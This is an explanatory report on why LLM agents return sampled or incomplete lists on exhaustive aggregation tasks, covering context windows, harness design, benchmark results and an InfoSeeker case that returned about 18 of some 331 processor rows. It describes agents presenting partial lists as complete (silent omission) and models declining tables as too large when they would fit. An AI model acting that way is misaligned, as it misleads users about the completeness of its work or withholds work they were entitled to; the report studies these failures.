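# Why LLM agents return sampled subsets instead of exhaustive lists when aggregation exceeds the context window

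## What must an agent do to return a complete list?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, like a search engine or a database, that it can use over many steps to carry out a task. One common task is to list every item that meets some condition, such as every clinical trial of a type of vaccine or every bridge that opened in a country in a given decade. Agents often return only part of such a list, and the answer does not always show that items are missing.

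An agent may return an incomplete list because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and the pages behind a long list can exceed that limit several times over. But the list can be just as short when the model has plenty of room for more text, if a search tool returns only its top results or the model stops early. Telling these causes apart requires a basic understanding of how an agent works.

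### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters or whole words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for its Gemini models, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with the tokenizer the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 750,000 with earlier ones. A limit in tokens is therefore only a rough guide to how many pages an agent can read.

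The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in a single request and its reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Nearly everything counts toward it: the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far with all its documents, and the model's output, including its reasoning. Text outside the window doesn't affect the reply, except for what the model learned from it in training.

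A research task usually takes more than one call, so agents run in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a search query or the address of a page to open. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call and adds the tool result (the text that comes back) to the conversation. It then sends the conversation back to the model, which either writes another tool call or answers.

Each new call normally carries the whole history, so a page the agent opened at step three still takes up room at step fifty. Caching the repeated text lowers the price, but Anthropic notes that cached tokens still occupy the window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how a harness can make room by clearing old tool results or through compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary. Both methods let the agent keep working, but either can remove a detail that the final list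 needs.

### One fact or every item

An agent asked when a particular bridge opened can stop at the first good source, however many other pages mention the bridge. If the user asks for every bridge in the country that opened in the 1960s, any page the agent hasn't read might contain another one.

The second request is an aggregation task because its answer depends on all the relevant items in a body of data. Counting and comparing are aggregation too. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks that test this ability, contrasts it with retrieval, where the answer depends on a small fraction of the text and the rest is noise. In the *OOLONG* tasks, a model has to identify the relevant passages, classify each one and combine the results. Some questions depend on every line of the input. The individual judgements are easy by design, so the hard part is making all of them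 and keeping track.

Bertsch and colleagues put the data in the model's context window, but an agent on the open web has to collect it first. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests of search agents mostly asked for single answers and so encouraged agents to look for one piece of information. Many of its 900 tasks require an exhaustive set of answers.

### The steps of a listing task

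The agent must first find the candidates. Often no single source lists them all, and Gupta and colleagues note that an agent may have to visit hundreds of sources to build a master list. For the bridges, it might combine an encyclopedia's categories with regional road records and a few dozen searches.

Next, the agent fetches the details. A search result may give a bridge's name but not its opening date, so the agent has to open the page. Items can be lost at this step because a source splits its results into pages that the agent must request one by one (pagination), or because a tool cuts off long text at a fixed limit (truncation).

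The same bridge may appear under an official name, a local name and a road number, so the agent has to merge duplicates. Any it misses stay in the list as repeated entries, but merging two different bridges because their names are similar removes one that should be there.

Then the agent must decide when the search is finished, which is perhaps the hardest step. A search for one fact ends when the agent finds it, but a search for all items usually has no such signal. The agent has to distinguish, as Gupta and colleagues put it, absence of evidence from evidence of absence. This is easier for some questions than others. One of their tasks asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data. The agent can finish this task by checking every country on a fixed list. Another of their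 examples, all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines begun in 2024, has no ready-made list of candidates, so the agent has to judge when further searching would add nothing.

The agent writes the list only after collecting the material. It can still omit an item if the model overlooks it in that material.

### The token budget

For the model to write its answer with all the evidence in view, the following must hold:

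instructions + accumulated tool results + reasoning + answer ≤ context window

Suppose an agent has to list all of a country's bridges that opened in the 1960s. There are 400 candidates, of which 120 qualify, and the agent has to open a long article on each candidate to find its opening date. The agent's context window holds 1,000,000 tokens.

| Part of the budget | Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
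| Instructions and tool descriptions | | 20,000 |
| Search results | 40 searches of 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Reasoning and tool calls | | 74,000 |
| Final list | 120 entries of 50 | 6,000 |
| Articles on the candidates | 400 articles of 5,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Total | | 2,200,000 |

The final list accounts for less than 0.3% of the total. The window could hold more than a hundred copies of it, but not all the articles needed to produce it. The other four entries leave 800,000 tokens, enough for 160 articles. If the qualifying bridges are spread evenly among the candidates, the agent will find 48 of the 120 in those articles.

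These numbers depend on the length of the articles. At 2,000 tokens each, all 400 would just fit. The calculation also assumes that every article stays in the window. A harness that removed each article after the model noted the opening date would need far less room, but the list would then depend on the quality of the notes. Even if everything fits, the answer may be incomplete, because models become less accurate as their input grows, an effect called context rot.

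A call overflows when it needs more tokens than the context window allows. Overflow by itself is hard to miss. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the model reaches the limit while writing, recent Claude models stop and return a code that gives the reason. A partial list that looks finished must therefore have another cause. For example, the harness may drop or summarize text before the limit, or the model may stop opening pages and answer from those it has.

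Most Claude models also don't receive a running count of the space left in their context window. Anthropic's interface supplies one automatically only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two older models. Developers can set an explicit budget for other models that support it.

Reasoning can grow until it leaves no room for an answer, even though its entry in the table looks small. Bertsch and colleagues examined 2,400 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, on their artificial aggregation tasks. About 56% of the traces gave no answer, and about 76% stopped mid-sentence. The researchers suspect that the model tried to label every example before working out which ones mattered, and ran out of tokens. A small Qwen model could output up to 256,000 tokens and almost always used all of them on reasoning.

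### The limits of current models

The example's window of one million tokens is typical of late 2026. The figures below come from the developers' documentation: Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) and the model guide from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The OpenAI figures are for GPT-6 Astra and may not apply to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

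| Model | Context window (tokens) | Limits on input and output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Output up to 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | Input up to 922,000, output up to 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576 | Output up to 65,536 per segment, extendable |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up to 1,000,000 | Input and output together must fit in the window |

OpenAI's input and output limits add up exactly to the context window, so the full output allowance is available however long the input is. Google Cloud lets developers extend a Gemini 4 Neon reply over several segments until input and output together fill the window. Google counts reasoning and tool calls as output.

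An output limit of 128,000 tokens has room for 2,560 entries of 50 tokens each if the model uses no tokens for reasoning, so the limit will rarely cut off a list of short entries. A table with 500 tokens per row would reach the limit after 256 rows.

A product may offer a smaller context window than the model itself supports. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* listed a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat application and 1,000,000 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Older models had much smaller windows in any product. Anthropic lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, with at most 32,000 for output. Results from 2025 often concern 200,000-token windows.

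### Scoring a list

Researchers compare an agent's list with a reference list that people have checked. Recall is the share of the items that should be in the list that are in it. Precision is the share of the items in the list that belong there. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Strict success counts an answer only if nothing is missing, wrong or extra. Suppose the correct list has ten items, and five agents give different answers:

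| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct items | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| 6 correct, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | No |
| 9 correct items | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |
| 10 correct, 2 wrong | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | No |
| 10 correct items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

An answer with nine of ten correct items and no mistakes has a higher F1 than one with all ten and two mistakes. Someone who needs a complete list might well prefer the second answer, because a reader can check the entries and remove the wrong ones, but a missing item has no entry to check. Recall measures completeness more directly than F1 does.

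Gupta and colleagues base their main ranking on F1 averaged over all tasks. They report strict success separately, as "fully correct". The two can differ widely, especially on long lists. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of finding each item, it will find all of a ten-item list about 90% of the time but all of a hundred-item list only about 37% of the time. Real omissions are probably not independent, since an agent that leaves one page unread can miss many items at once, but an agent can still have a high average F1 and return few complete lists.

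Some tasks require a table with several facts about each item. Item F1 then scores individual cells, while row F1 counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is correct. If a row has one wrong date, only that cell counts as an error under item F1, but the whole row does under row F1.

### Silent omission and disclosed partial answers

The agent that read 160 of the 400 articles and found 48 bridges might list them under the heading "Bridges opened in the 1960s" without further comment. This is a silent omission, a partial answer presented as if it were complete. If the agent adds that it checked only 160 of the 400 candidates, the same list becomes a disclosed partial answer. Neither term implies a reason for the missing items.

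If the agent discloses that 240 candidates remain, the user can ask it to continue or check them some other way. If it doesn't, the user may take 48 as the total and, for example, plan an inspection programme around it. A stock remark that a list "may not be exhaustive" falls between these cases. It admits possible gaps but doesn't tell the user how much is missing or where to look, and an agent could attach the same remark to a complete list.

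Recall, precision and F1 don't measure whether an agent discloses that its list is incomplete. Both versions contain the same items, so both have a recall of 0.4. Gupta and colleagues grade only the final set that an agent submits, so disclosing a gap doesn't improve its score. To measure silent omission, a grader must also read the text around the list.

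## How did one agent come to return 18 processors instead of hundreds?

The bridge example was invented, but *InfoSeeker* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real run in which an agent exceeded its input limit and returned about 18 rows of a table that should have had hundreds. InfoSeeker is a system in which a host agent plans the work, managers divide each step into subtasks, and workers run the searches. The host and managers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the workers used the smaller GPT-5-mini, both from 2025.

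### The request and the run

The task is one of 200 in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well agents fill large tables with facts from the web. The user wants every processor based on Zen, a family of core designs, that the chipmaker AMD released between Lisa Su's appointment as chief executive in 2014 and the end of 2023. The answer must be a single table with 12 technical columns. The user also tells the agent not to ask questions or arbitrarily omit cells.

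The host planned a complete, sorted database of desktop, mobile and server processors, as requested, and noted that this meant collecting hundreds of products. The short answer therefore didn't come from misreading the task.

The host asked the search manager for full product lists for each generation of Zen, but the manager divided the work by product type. It set up subtasks for desktop processors, mobile processors and APUs (AMD's name for processors with built-in graphics), and another to find official specifications for cross-checking. Lee and colleagues' summary of the run includes no subtask for server processors. If that summary is complete, the table would have lacked AMD's server range even if every search had succeeded.

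The APU subtask then failed. It scraped entire tables covering hundreds of processors, and all that text went into the language model's input. The call came to 299,751 tokens, over the limit of 272,000, so the API rejected it. The system then returned about 18 "representative" rows instead of the full table and explained how the user could export the rest from TechPowerUp, a hardware website.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the context limit forced the system to fall back on an incomplete answer. The error explains why the APU list was missing, but not the missing desktop and mobile processors, which belonged to other subtasks. Lee and colleagues don't report what the searches for those subtasks returned. The searches may have failed too, or the system may have found more rows than it put in its answer.

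### The token arithmetic

The call exceeded the limit by 27,751 tokens, or about 10%. Cutting a little over 9% of the input would have made it fit.

To compare this with the size of the answer, one needs the number of rows in the correct table. Lee and colleagues say only that there are hundreds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Web2BigTable*, a paper with several of the same authors, give 331 rows for the same task. If a cell takes six tokens on average, which seems reasonable for entries like a core count or a clock speed, the full table needs:

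331 rows × 12 cells × 6 tokens = 23,832 tokens

The rejected input was more than twelve times as long as the table would be. Even at 20 tokens per cell, the table would take 79,440 tokens, and its cells would have to average about 75 tokens to match the rejected input. As with the bridges, the answer could have fit in the context window even though the raw material did not.

The count of 331 is slightly uncertain. Huang and colleagues give the final year as 2024, not 2023, so their table may cover a longer period. The count also conflicts with Wong and colleagues' breakdown of the 200 tasks. A table of 331 rows and 12 columns has 3,972 cells, but no English task in the breakdown has between 3,000 and 5,000. Wong and colleagues call their breakdown "projected", so it may not match the final data. If the table had 2,000 to 3,000 cells, it would have between 167 and 250 rows and need even fewer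 tokens. If it had more than 5,000 cells, it would have at least 417 rows and need upwards of 30,000 tokens. The answer would still be far smaller than the input that failed, unless the table had vastly more than 5,000 cells.

The call would have fit within GPT-6 Astra's input limit, which is about three times as large. But the model would still have had to pick out every processor from the scraped text and copy each one's details correctly.

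### An overflow inside a single subtask

InfoSeeker uses context isolation, meaning each worker has its own context and passes only its result upward. Lee and colleagues chose this design to keep contexts from filling up, but one still filled up.

The isolation protected the host, which receives only its own instructions and the managers' replies. The scraped tables never reached it, so the run could continue to an answer. But isolation limits what agents pass to each other, not how much text a tool returns to a single worker, and the APU list was too large for one worker. The manager had divided the work by topic, and nothing in the published account suggests that it estimated how much text each topic would bring in.

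The overflow made the original subtask impossible, but the system had options other than returning a sample. After the workers reply, an InfoSeeker manager reviews the results and can issue new subtasks before it reports to the host. The manager could have split the APU list by generation, for example. Two equal halves would have been about 150,000 tokens each, well within the limit. The host could also have asked the managers for files and code to download the data and process it with a script. Lee and colleagues describe no such attempt.

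### How far the case generalizes

This run shows that an agent can correctly plan an exhaustive search, hit a token limit in one subtask, and end with a sample, but one run can't establish how often this happens. Lee and colleagues chose it as one of two example failures, one from each set of tasks they used. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, where the same prompt can produce different outputs, so another attempt at the AMD table might have gone differently. Nobody repeated the run with a larger limit or different instructions, which would have helped separate the causes.

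Results from other systems on the same task give some context. Huang and colleagues report how many rows several of them returned:

| Approach | Rows returned | Share of 331 |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeeker | About 18 | 5% |
| One single agent | 35 | 11% |
| Another single agent | 48 | 15% |
| Several agents, default division of the task | 137 | 41% |

The shares are upper limits on recall, because some of the rows may be wrong. All four approaches fell well short, so the poor result was not unique to InfoSeeker. Huang and colleagues then had their own system divide the task by product line, and it reached an item F1 of 96%. That system used two lightweight models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so a nearly complete table did not require a more powerful model. However, the system had the advantage of having learned how to divide tasks from 20 practice queries, which Huang and colleagues made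 by altering the parameters of benchmark tasks.

The table's width may have contributed to the failure along with its length. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a set of 228 similar tasks in Korean, the number of items did not by itself drive failure. Some sets, such as sports seasons, are easy to list systematically. Tables were harder if they had many columns or if a row could only be identified by two attributes together. The AMD table is fairly wide, with 12 columns.

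### The instructions on partial answers

Lee and colleagues publish the system prompts for the host and managers, which are the standing instructions each agent receives before it starts work. Several of them favour a partial answer.

The host must always produce the format the user requests and must never decline because data are missing. It can fill gaps with "N/A" or the best available data. Under a separate rule, a partial or "best-effort" response in the correct format is preferable to declining.

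The search manager has a more specific rule for when the user wants a comprehensive list. If it can find only 80% of the list, it should "return the 80% and note the remaining 20%". It should also prefer a best-effort list with a disclaimer to a refusal, and it may not ask the user for clarification. The user in the AMD task had ruled out questions too, so the agent couldn't ask whether to split the table into several parts or start with desktop processors.

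The fallback was partly prescribed. The system's instructions didn't allow it to refuse, and its user didn't allow it to ask a question. Once it had decided that it couldn't deliver the whole table, it could only keep working or return something incomplete.

Yet the prompts don't prescribe a sample of 18, which is about 5% of the 331 rows and far below 80%. The rule for the search manager applies to a list it has tried and failed to complete, and requires it to return everything it has found rather than a few representative rows. The manager must also identify what is missing after each batch of searches and plan new queries to fill the gaps. The prompts made a partial answer acceptable, but its size and form seem to have come from the model.

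Some other rules may have made the overflow more likely. The host must not ask managers to shorten data unless the user wants that, so results tend to be long. The search manager should send three to five queries at a time and avoid near-duplicates. This saves effort on most tasks, but with hundreds of processors it can leave each query with a lot to cover. The limit was evidently not strict, since InfoSeeker averaged 8.6 subtasks per step on the English tasks.

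The agent that controls a web browser must retry a failed subtask up to three times, changing the instructions if necessary, and then try other approaches until it has exhausted them. The search manager, which handled the AMD task, has no comparable rule for errors. A similar rule might have led it to break up the APU list, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

Like InfoSeeker's prompt, the one in *A-MapReduce* (2026), another system for filling large tables, instructs the agent to finish with the available data if gaps remain after a targeted attempt to close them. But the agent must settle the full list of items before looking up their details, and it leaves a cell empty if it can't find a detail. If that procedure works, a processor with missing specifications still has a row, so the reader can see the gap, whereas InfoSeeker's answer had no rows for the missing processors.

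A practical reason to return a partial answer is that it can score higher than a refusal. Wong and colleagues give a score of zero to any response without a valid table, while InfoSeeker's 18 rows, if all correct, would earn a row F1 of about 0.10. Under strict success, however, a refusal and a sample both score zero.

Wong and colleagues found that models sometimes declined a task on the grounds that the information was too extensive for a single output. That would be wrong for many tables, since the average English task in their set calls for about 939 cells, or fewer than 6,000 tokens at six tokens per cell.

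### The disclaimer

InfoSeeker disclosed that its answer was partial. It described its rows as representative and referred the user to TechPowerUp for a full list. Someone who read the whole response would be unlikely to think AMD had released only 18 processors in those years.

The part of the disclosure that Lee and colleagues quote gives no total and doesn't mention that the APU search had failed. From that wording alone, the user couldn't tell whether 20 processors were missing or 300, or which product lines the system had successfully searched.

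The disclaimer was also easy to lose. Lee and colleagues tell the host not to include any additional information in its final response, which, read strictly, would exclude a disclaimer. In this run the disclaimer appeared, but outside the table. Wong and colleagues' scoring compares only the table with the reference, so the disclaimer could not affect the score. A program that copied the table into a spreadsheet would also leave out the disclaimer, and anyone who opened the spreadsheet would find 18 processors with no sign that the list was incomplete.

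## How often are agents' lists incomplete?

The AMD table was a single run, and Lee and colleagues chose it because it failed. To measure how common such failures are, researchers give agents many tasks whose full answers they already have. In 2025, the best agents produced a flawless large table about one time in twenty. By August 2026, the rate was about one in five for large tables and about three in four for tasks with shorter answers.

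### The WideSearch tasks and their results

Wong and colleagues based WideSearch's 200 tasks on real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. For each task, an annotator searched the web exhaustively and compiled a reference table. The researchers dropped any task that a model could complete in full from memory, and any that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. They then had a commercial agent try each remaining task, and revised the task or its table if their grading software and human experts disagreed about the result by more than 5%.

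This selection makes the tasks harder than most everyday requests, so the results show how agents handle large lists but not how often ordinary users get incomplete ones.

The software matches the rows of an agent's table to the reference by a key, such as the date of a concert, and compares the cells. It applies fixed rules to dates, numbers and links, and a language model judges text that can be worded in several ways. On a sample of 200 answers, its judgements matched human experts' about 98% of the time.

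Each system tried every task four times. OpenAI's o3 working with subagents had the highest average strict success rate, at 5.1%. o3 alone reached 4.5%, and the other single agents ranged from 0.4% to 2.6%. Their item F1 was much higher, between 41% and 58%.

People found the tasks hard too. Ten participants each worked alone on two tasks, with any tools they liked and no time limit. They completed four of the 20 tables (20%) without a mistake and had an item F1 of 82.4%. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be between 8% and 42%. Wong and colleagues say that several people who check each other's work can get close to 100%, but the reference tables came from much the same process, so that score is high almost by definition. If the annotators overlooked an item, an agent that found it would fail for having an extra row.

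### Missing entries and unopened pages

Precision and recall give a better idea than strict success of what went wrong in a table. A wrong cell lowers both, an extra cell lowers only precision, and a missing cell lowers only recall. In Wong and colleagues' results, recall was below precision for every system in both languages, whether they counted cells or whole rows. The figures for single agents on all 200 tasks were:

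| Model | Item precision | Item recall | Searches per task | Pages opened per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% | 55.3% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.1% | 51.3% | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.8% | 49.8% | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0% | 48.0% | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, without reasoning | 64.6% | 45.2% | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 60.8% | 44.9% | 22.1 | 1.1 |
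| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 37.2% | 2.9 | 1.4 |

For a single table, recall divided by precision equals the number of cells in the answer divided by the number in the reference. Applying this formula to these averages is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the agents' tables were between 65% and 82% as large as the reference tables. Many of the cells in the agents' tables were also wrong.

For the single agents, the gap between precision and recall averaged 19 points on the Chinese tasks and 13 points on the English ones. Wong and colleagues project that the Chinese tables have about twice as many cells, so agents may omit a larger share of the contents when tables are longer. Alternatively, the agents' search tool, which used Bing, may have covered Chinese sources less well.

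The agents also opened very few pages. On a subset of 100 tasks, human annotators consulted 44 pages on average and took 2 hours and 20 minutes, while single agents opened between one and six pages. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the annotators checked some facts in several sources, and the agents' search tool returned a summary of each page, so an agent could learn something from a page without opening it. Still, most of these tables hold hundreds of facts, and two or three pages will rarely contain them all.

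The agents read so little that most of these runs probably came nowhere near the context limit. o3 averaged 13 searches and six pages, which comes to about 62,000 tokens at the sizes assumed in the bridge example (2,500 tokens per search and 5,000 per page), well within the 200,000-token windows of the time. Some runs did overflow because the model wrote very long intermediate steps or got stuck in a loop, but the averages suggest that most missing entries had other causes, such as stopping early.

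### The odds of a complete list

One WideSearch task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, and therefore 2,665 cells. With independent errors, as in the earlier example of a hundred-item list, the chance of getting every entry right is the chance for one entry raised to the power of the number of entries:

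| Chance of getting each entry right | All 533 concerts present | All 2,665 cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 59% | 7% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 77% |

The agents of 2025 had recall far below 99%. Even with 99% recall, an agent would return a complete list only once in 200 attempts, although it would miss about five concerts on average.

A complete list is more likely if omissions cluster. Suppose the concerts are spread evenly over six web pages, one for each of six tours, and the agent has a 99% chance of reading each page in full. The average recall is still 99%, but the list is complete about 94% of the time. An incomplete list usually lacks a whole tour of about 89 concerts. Average recall can be the same for an agent that regularly drops a few scattered entries and one that occasionally loses a whole page, though the two problems would need quite different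 remedies.

Repeating the task helps with single facts much more than with whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and kept the best attempt. Item F1 rose to nearly 80%, but even with 128 tries the model produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. Users couldn't match even these results by repeating a task, because picking the best attempt required the reference table.

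### Shorter answers in DeepSearchQA

DeepSearchQA, which Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026, asks for lists or single answers instead of wide tables. Three reviewers researched each of its 900 questions without seeing the proposed answer. The researchers then resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous questions.

Responses fall into four categories. A fully correct response, which counts as a strict success, has every expected item and no wrong ones. A response that is correct with extraneous answers has every expected item plus at least one wrong one. A partially correct response has some but not all of the expected items, and a fully incorrect one has none. In the results below, the partially correct share is 100% minus the three published figures.

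| Category | Gemini Deep Research Agent | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 66.1% | 65.2% | 24.0% |
| Correct with extraneous answers | 10.3% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Partially correct | 13.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| Fully incorrect | 10.0% | 14.1% | 50.7% |

These categories measure incompleteness more directly than strict success alone. The Gemini agent found every expected item in 76% of the tasks (the sum of the first two rows) and missed at least one in the other 24%. Some questions have only one answer, so part of that 24% is wrong answers rather than incomplete lists.

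The Gemini agent's F1 was 81.9%, almost 16 points above its rate of fully correct responses. Gupta and colleagues call this the "last mile problem" and attribute it to two opposite errors. Some responses include most of the items but miss the obscure ones, and others include every item but add some that don't belong.

Sampling several responses per question raised the fully correct rate from 67.2% with one sample to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they chose among the samples. If they counted a question as solved when any of the eight was right, 85.7% is the share of questions the agent answered correctly at least once, and a user with eight different lists would still have to work out which one was complete. Under that scoring, two samples would have solved 89% of the questions if every attempt at every question had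 an independent 67.2% chance of success. The actual 74.5% implies that the agent is likely to fail again on a question it has failed once.

### Hidden subjects and short Korean tables

*DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with 220 questions in which an agent must work out whom or what the question is about before it can collect data for the table. One question describes a badminton player's career without naming him, and the agent must identify him and then list his competition results over a decade. The best system tested, the WebSailor agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.39% strict success.

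Most of these agents had web access but filled tables no better than the same models did without any tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an item F1 of 32% from memory alone and between 19% and 29% in the three agents built on it. In those agents, it often produced invalid tables or called tools incorrectly.

Lan and colleagues count an average of 451 cells per table in WideSearch, while Wong and colleagues' projection implies about 1,470. If the lower figure is right, agents fail even on tables of moderate size.

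The Korean benchmark *Ko-WideSearch* gives a more favourable picture of completeness. It scores whether the right rows are present separately from whether their cells are correct. (It calls the first score Item-F1, a name that elsewhere refers to cells.) GPT-5.5, the strongest of 20 models by row F1, scored 92.8% for the presence of rows but only 53.7% for row F1, and 19.3% of its tables were entirely correct. Claude Opus 4.7 got the rows substantially right in 82% of the tasks, but most of those tables had at least one wrong cell. On one subset, *Ko-WideSearch* measured the precision and recall of the rows separately and found them nearly equal, so these agents had no particular tendency to leave rows out.

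This seems to contradict WideSearch, but the Korean tables are much shorter. They average 19 rows, and the longest has 46. Larger sets were no harder within that range, but this is little evidence about a list of 533 concerts or 331 processors. The way the tables were made may also have favoured sets that are easy to list. One agent built each table, and the author accepted it only if a second agent, working from the question alone, produced nearly the same rows. Sets that agents tend to list incompletely would often have failed this check.

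### Scores from mid-2026

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, ran WideSearch and DeepSearchQA in August 2026 to compare search engines and search budgets. The models could read only the excerpts that a search returned, and could not open pages or run code.

According to OpenRouter's *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (2026), using the Perplexity search engine and up to 25 search turns, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest item F1, 84.0%, and completed 21 of 100 tables. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.4% and completed 22%, at about a fifth of the cost. Both models roughly match the people in Wong and colleagues' study, who had an item F1 of 82.4% and completed 20%. However, the people worked on only 20 tasks, and the questions have been public since 2025, so newer models' training data may include some of the answers.

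A larger search budget made a big difference on DeepSearchQA and a small one on WideSearch. All results in the table are for GPT-5.6 Sol using the Parallel search engine. The DeepSearchQA figures come from OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Search turns allowed | DeepSearchQA, fully correct | WideSearch, strict success | WideSearch, item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 13.0% | 77.4% |
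| 5 | 59.4% | 13.5% | 77.8% |
| 25 | 73.6% | 16.5% | 80.6% |

Many DeepSearchQA questions are chains in which one search depends on the result of another, so a single turn is often not enough. The item F1 of 77% on WideSearch after one turn is harder to explain, because the tables have hundreds of cells and the excerpts from one turn could hardly contain that many facts. The model probably filled in much of the table from memory. Wong and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer completely without tools, but not those that models could answer in large part, and they checked only models from 2025 or earlier.

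Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns had the best DeepSearchQA result, 77.0% on 745 of the 900 questions. It did poorly on WideSearch, where its item F1 never exceeded 68.2%. An agent that reliably completes short lists may therefore still do badly on large tables.

OpenRouter describes a case in which an agent was asked which universities appeared in each of three rankings. The correct answer had five names, but the agent returned only two, with a stated confidence of 55%. It had never searched specifically for one of the rankings. Five names and three short rankings would fit easily into any current context window, so the agent's choice of searches is a much more likely cause than a lack of space.

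The harness also matters a great deal. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four existing search agents on 100 randomly chosen WideSearch tasks. The average item F1 was 65.8%, almost 18 points below OpenRouter's best result for the same model, even though these agents could read whole pages. The two tests differ in their questions, search tools and reasoning settings, so the gap has no single explanation. The agents' calls averaged 46,700 input tokens, about a sixth of the limit that stopped InfoSeeker, so the typical call had ample room left, though some may have been far longer.

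Agents' recall is still lower than their precision on large tables. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports row precision between 56.9% and 59.0% for six systems on WideSearch, while row recall ranged from 48.8% for a simple agent loop to 55.8% for the paper's own system, which had an item F1 of 80.3%. The better systems therefore did better mainly because they missed fewer rows.

Developers publish their own scores, usually F1. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports an item F1 on WideSearch of 72.8% for a single agent and 79.0% with subagents. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 80.8% for the later Kimi K2.6. On DeepSearchQA, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports an F1 of 95.0% for Kimi K3, 94.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites Anthropic's figures of 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

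These scores are far above January 2026's top score of 81.9%, but an average F1 doesn't show how many lists were complete. When the Gemini agent's answer was not fully correct, its F1 averaged about 0.47. A model with an overall F1 of 95% would get about 91% of its answers fully correct if the rest also averaged 0.47, but only 75% if the rest averaged 0.8. OpenRouter's 77% can't show which estimate is closer, because its models could not open pages. All the models in these comparisons are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do better.

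### Which benchmarks can identify overflow?

Most of these benchmarks measure how much is missing without recording why. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their grading treats the agent as a black box, and suggest that future versions of DeepSearchQA could also record which pages it visited. Ko-WideSearch sorts failures by whether the table was unreadable, had the wrong rows or had wrong cells, but wrong rows can result from context overflow, a poor search or a decision to stop. Wong and colleagues list overflow among the failures they saw, alongside incorrect tool calls and refusals, but don't report how common each was.

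The exception is DeepWideSearch, in which Lan and colleagues found context overflow in 24.96% of cases. They don't specify whether the cases are all runs or only failed ones, how the figure varies between agents, or how many entries agents missed because of the overflow. A run that overflows after a poor search might have returned a short list even without overflowing. The figure also comes from 2025 systems on tasks that need especially long searches, so it can't serve as an estimate for current agents.

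To attribute missing items to context overflow, researchers would need the token count of every call, a record of any rejected or shortened input, and a second run with a larger context limit and everything else unchanged. OpenRouter's tests come close, since they hold the model fixed and change one setting at a time, but they vary the number of searches instead of the context limit. The large effect of this setting on DeepSearchQA shows that many lists were short because the agent hadn't been allowed to search further.

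## Where do items get lost between the source and the answer?

Benchmark scores rarely show where an agent lost an item, but there are only a few places where an item can disappear. A search tool may return only some of the matches, and the agent may not request the rest. The harness may shorten the results, and later delete or summarize them. Finally, the agent's list may exceed a length limit.

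These losses can happen even if the model reads its input perfectly. Whether it can respond to them depends on the signal it receives, which may be an error message, a flag that more results exist, a total count, or nothing.

### Searches that return only the top matches

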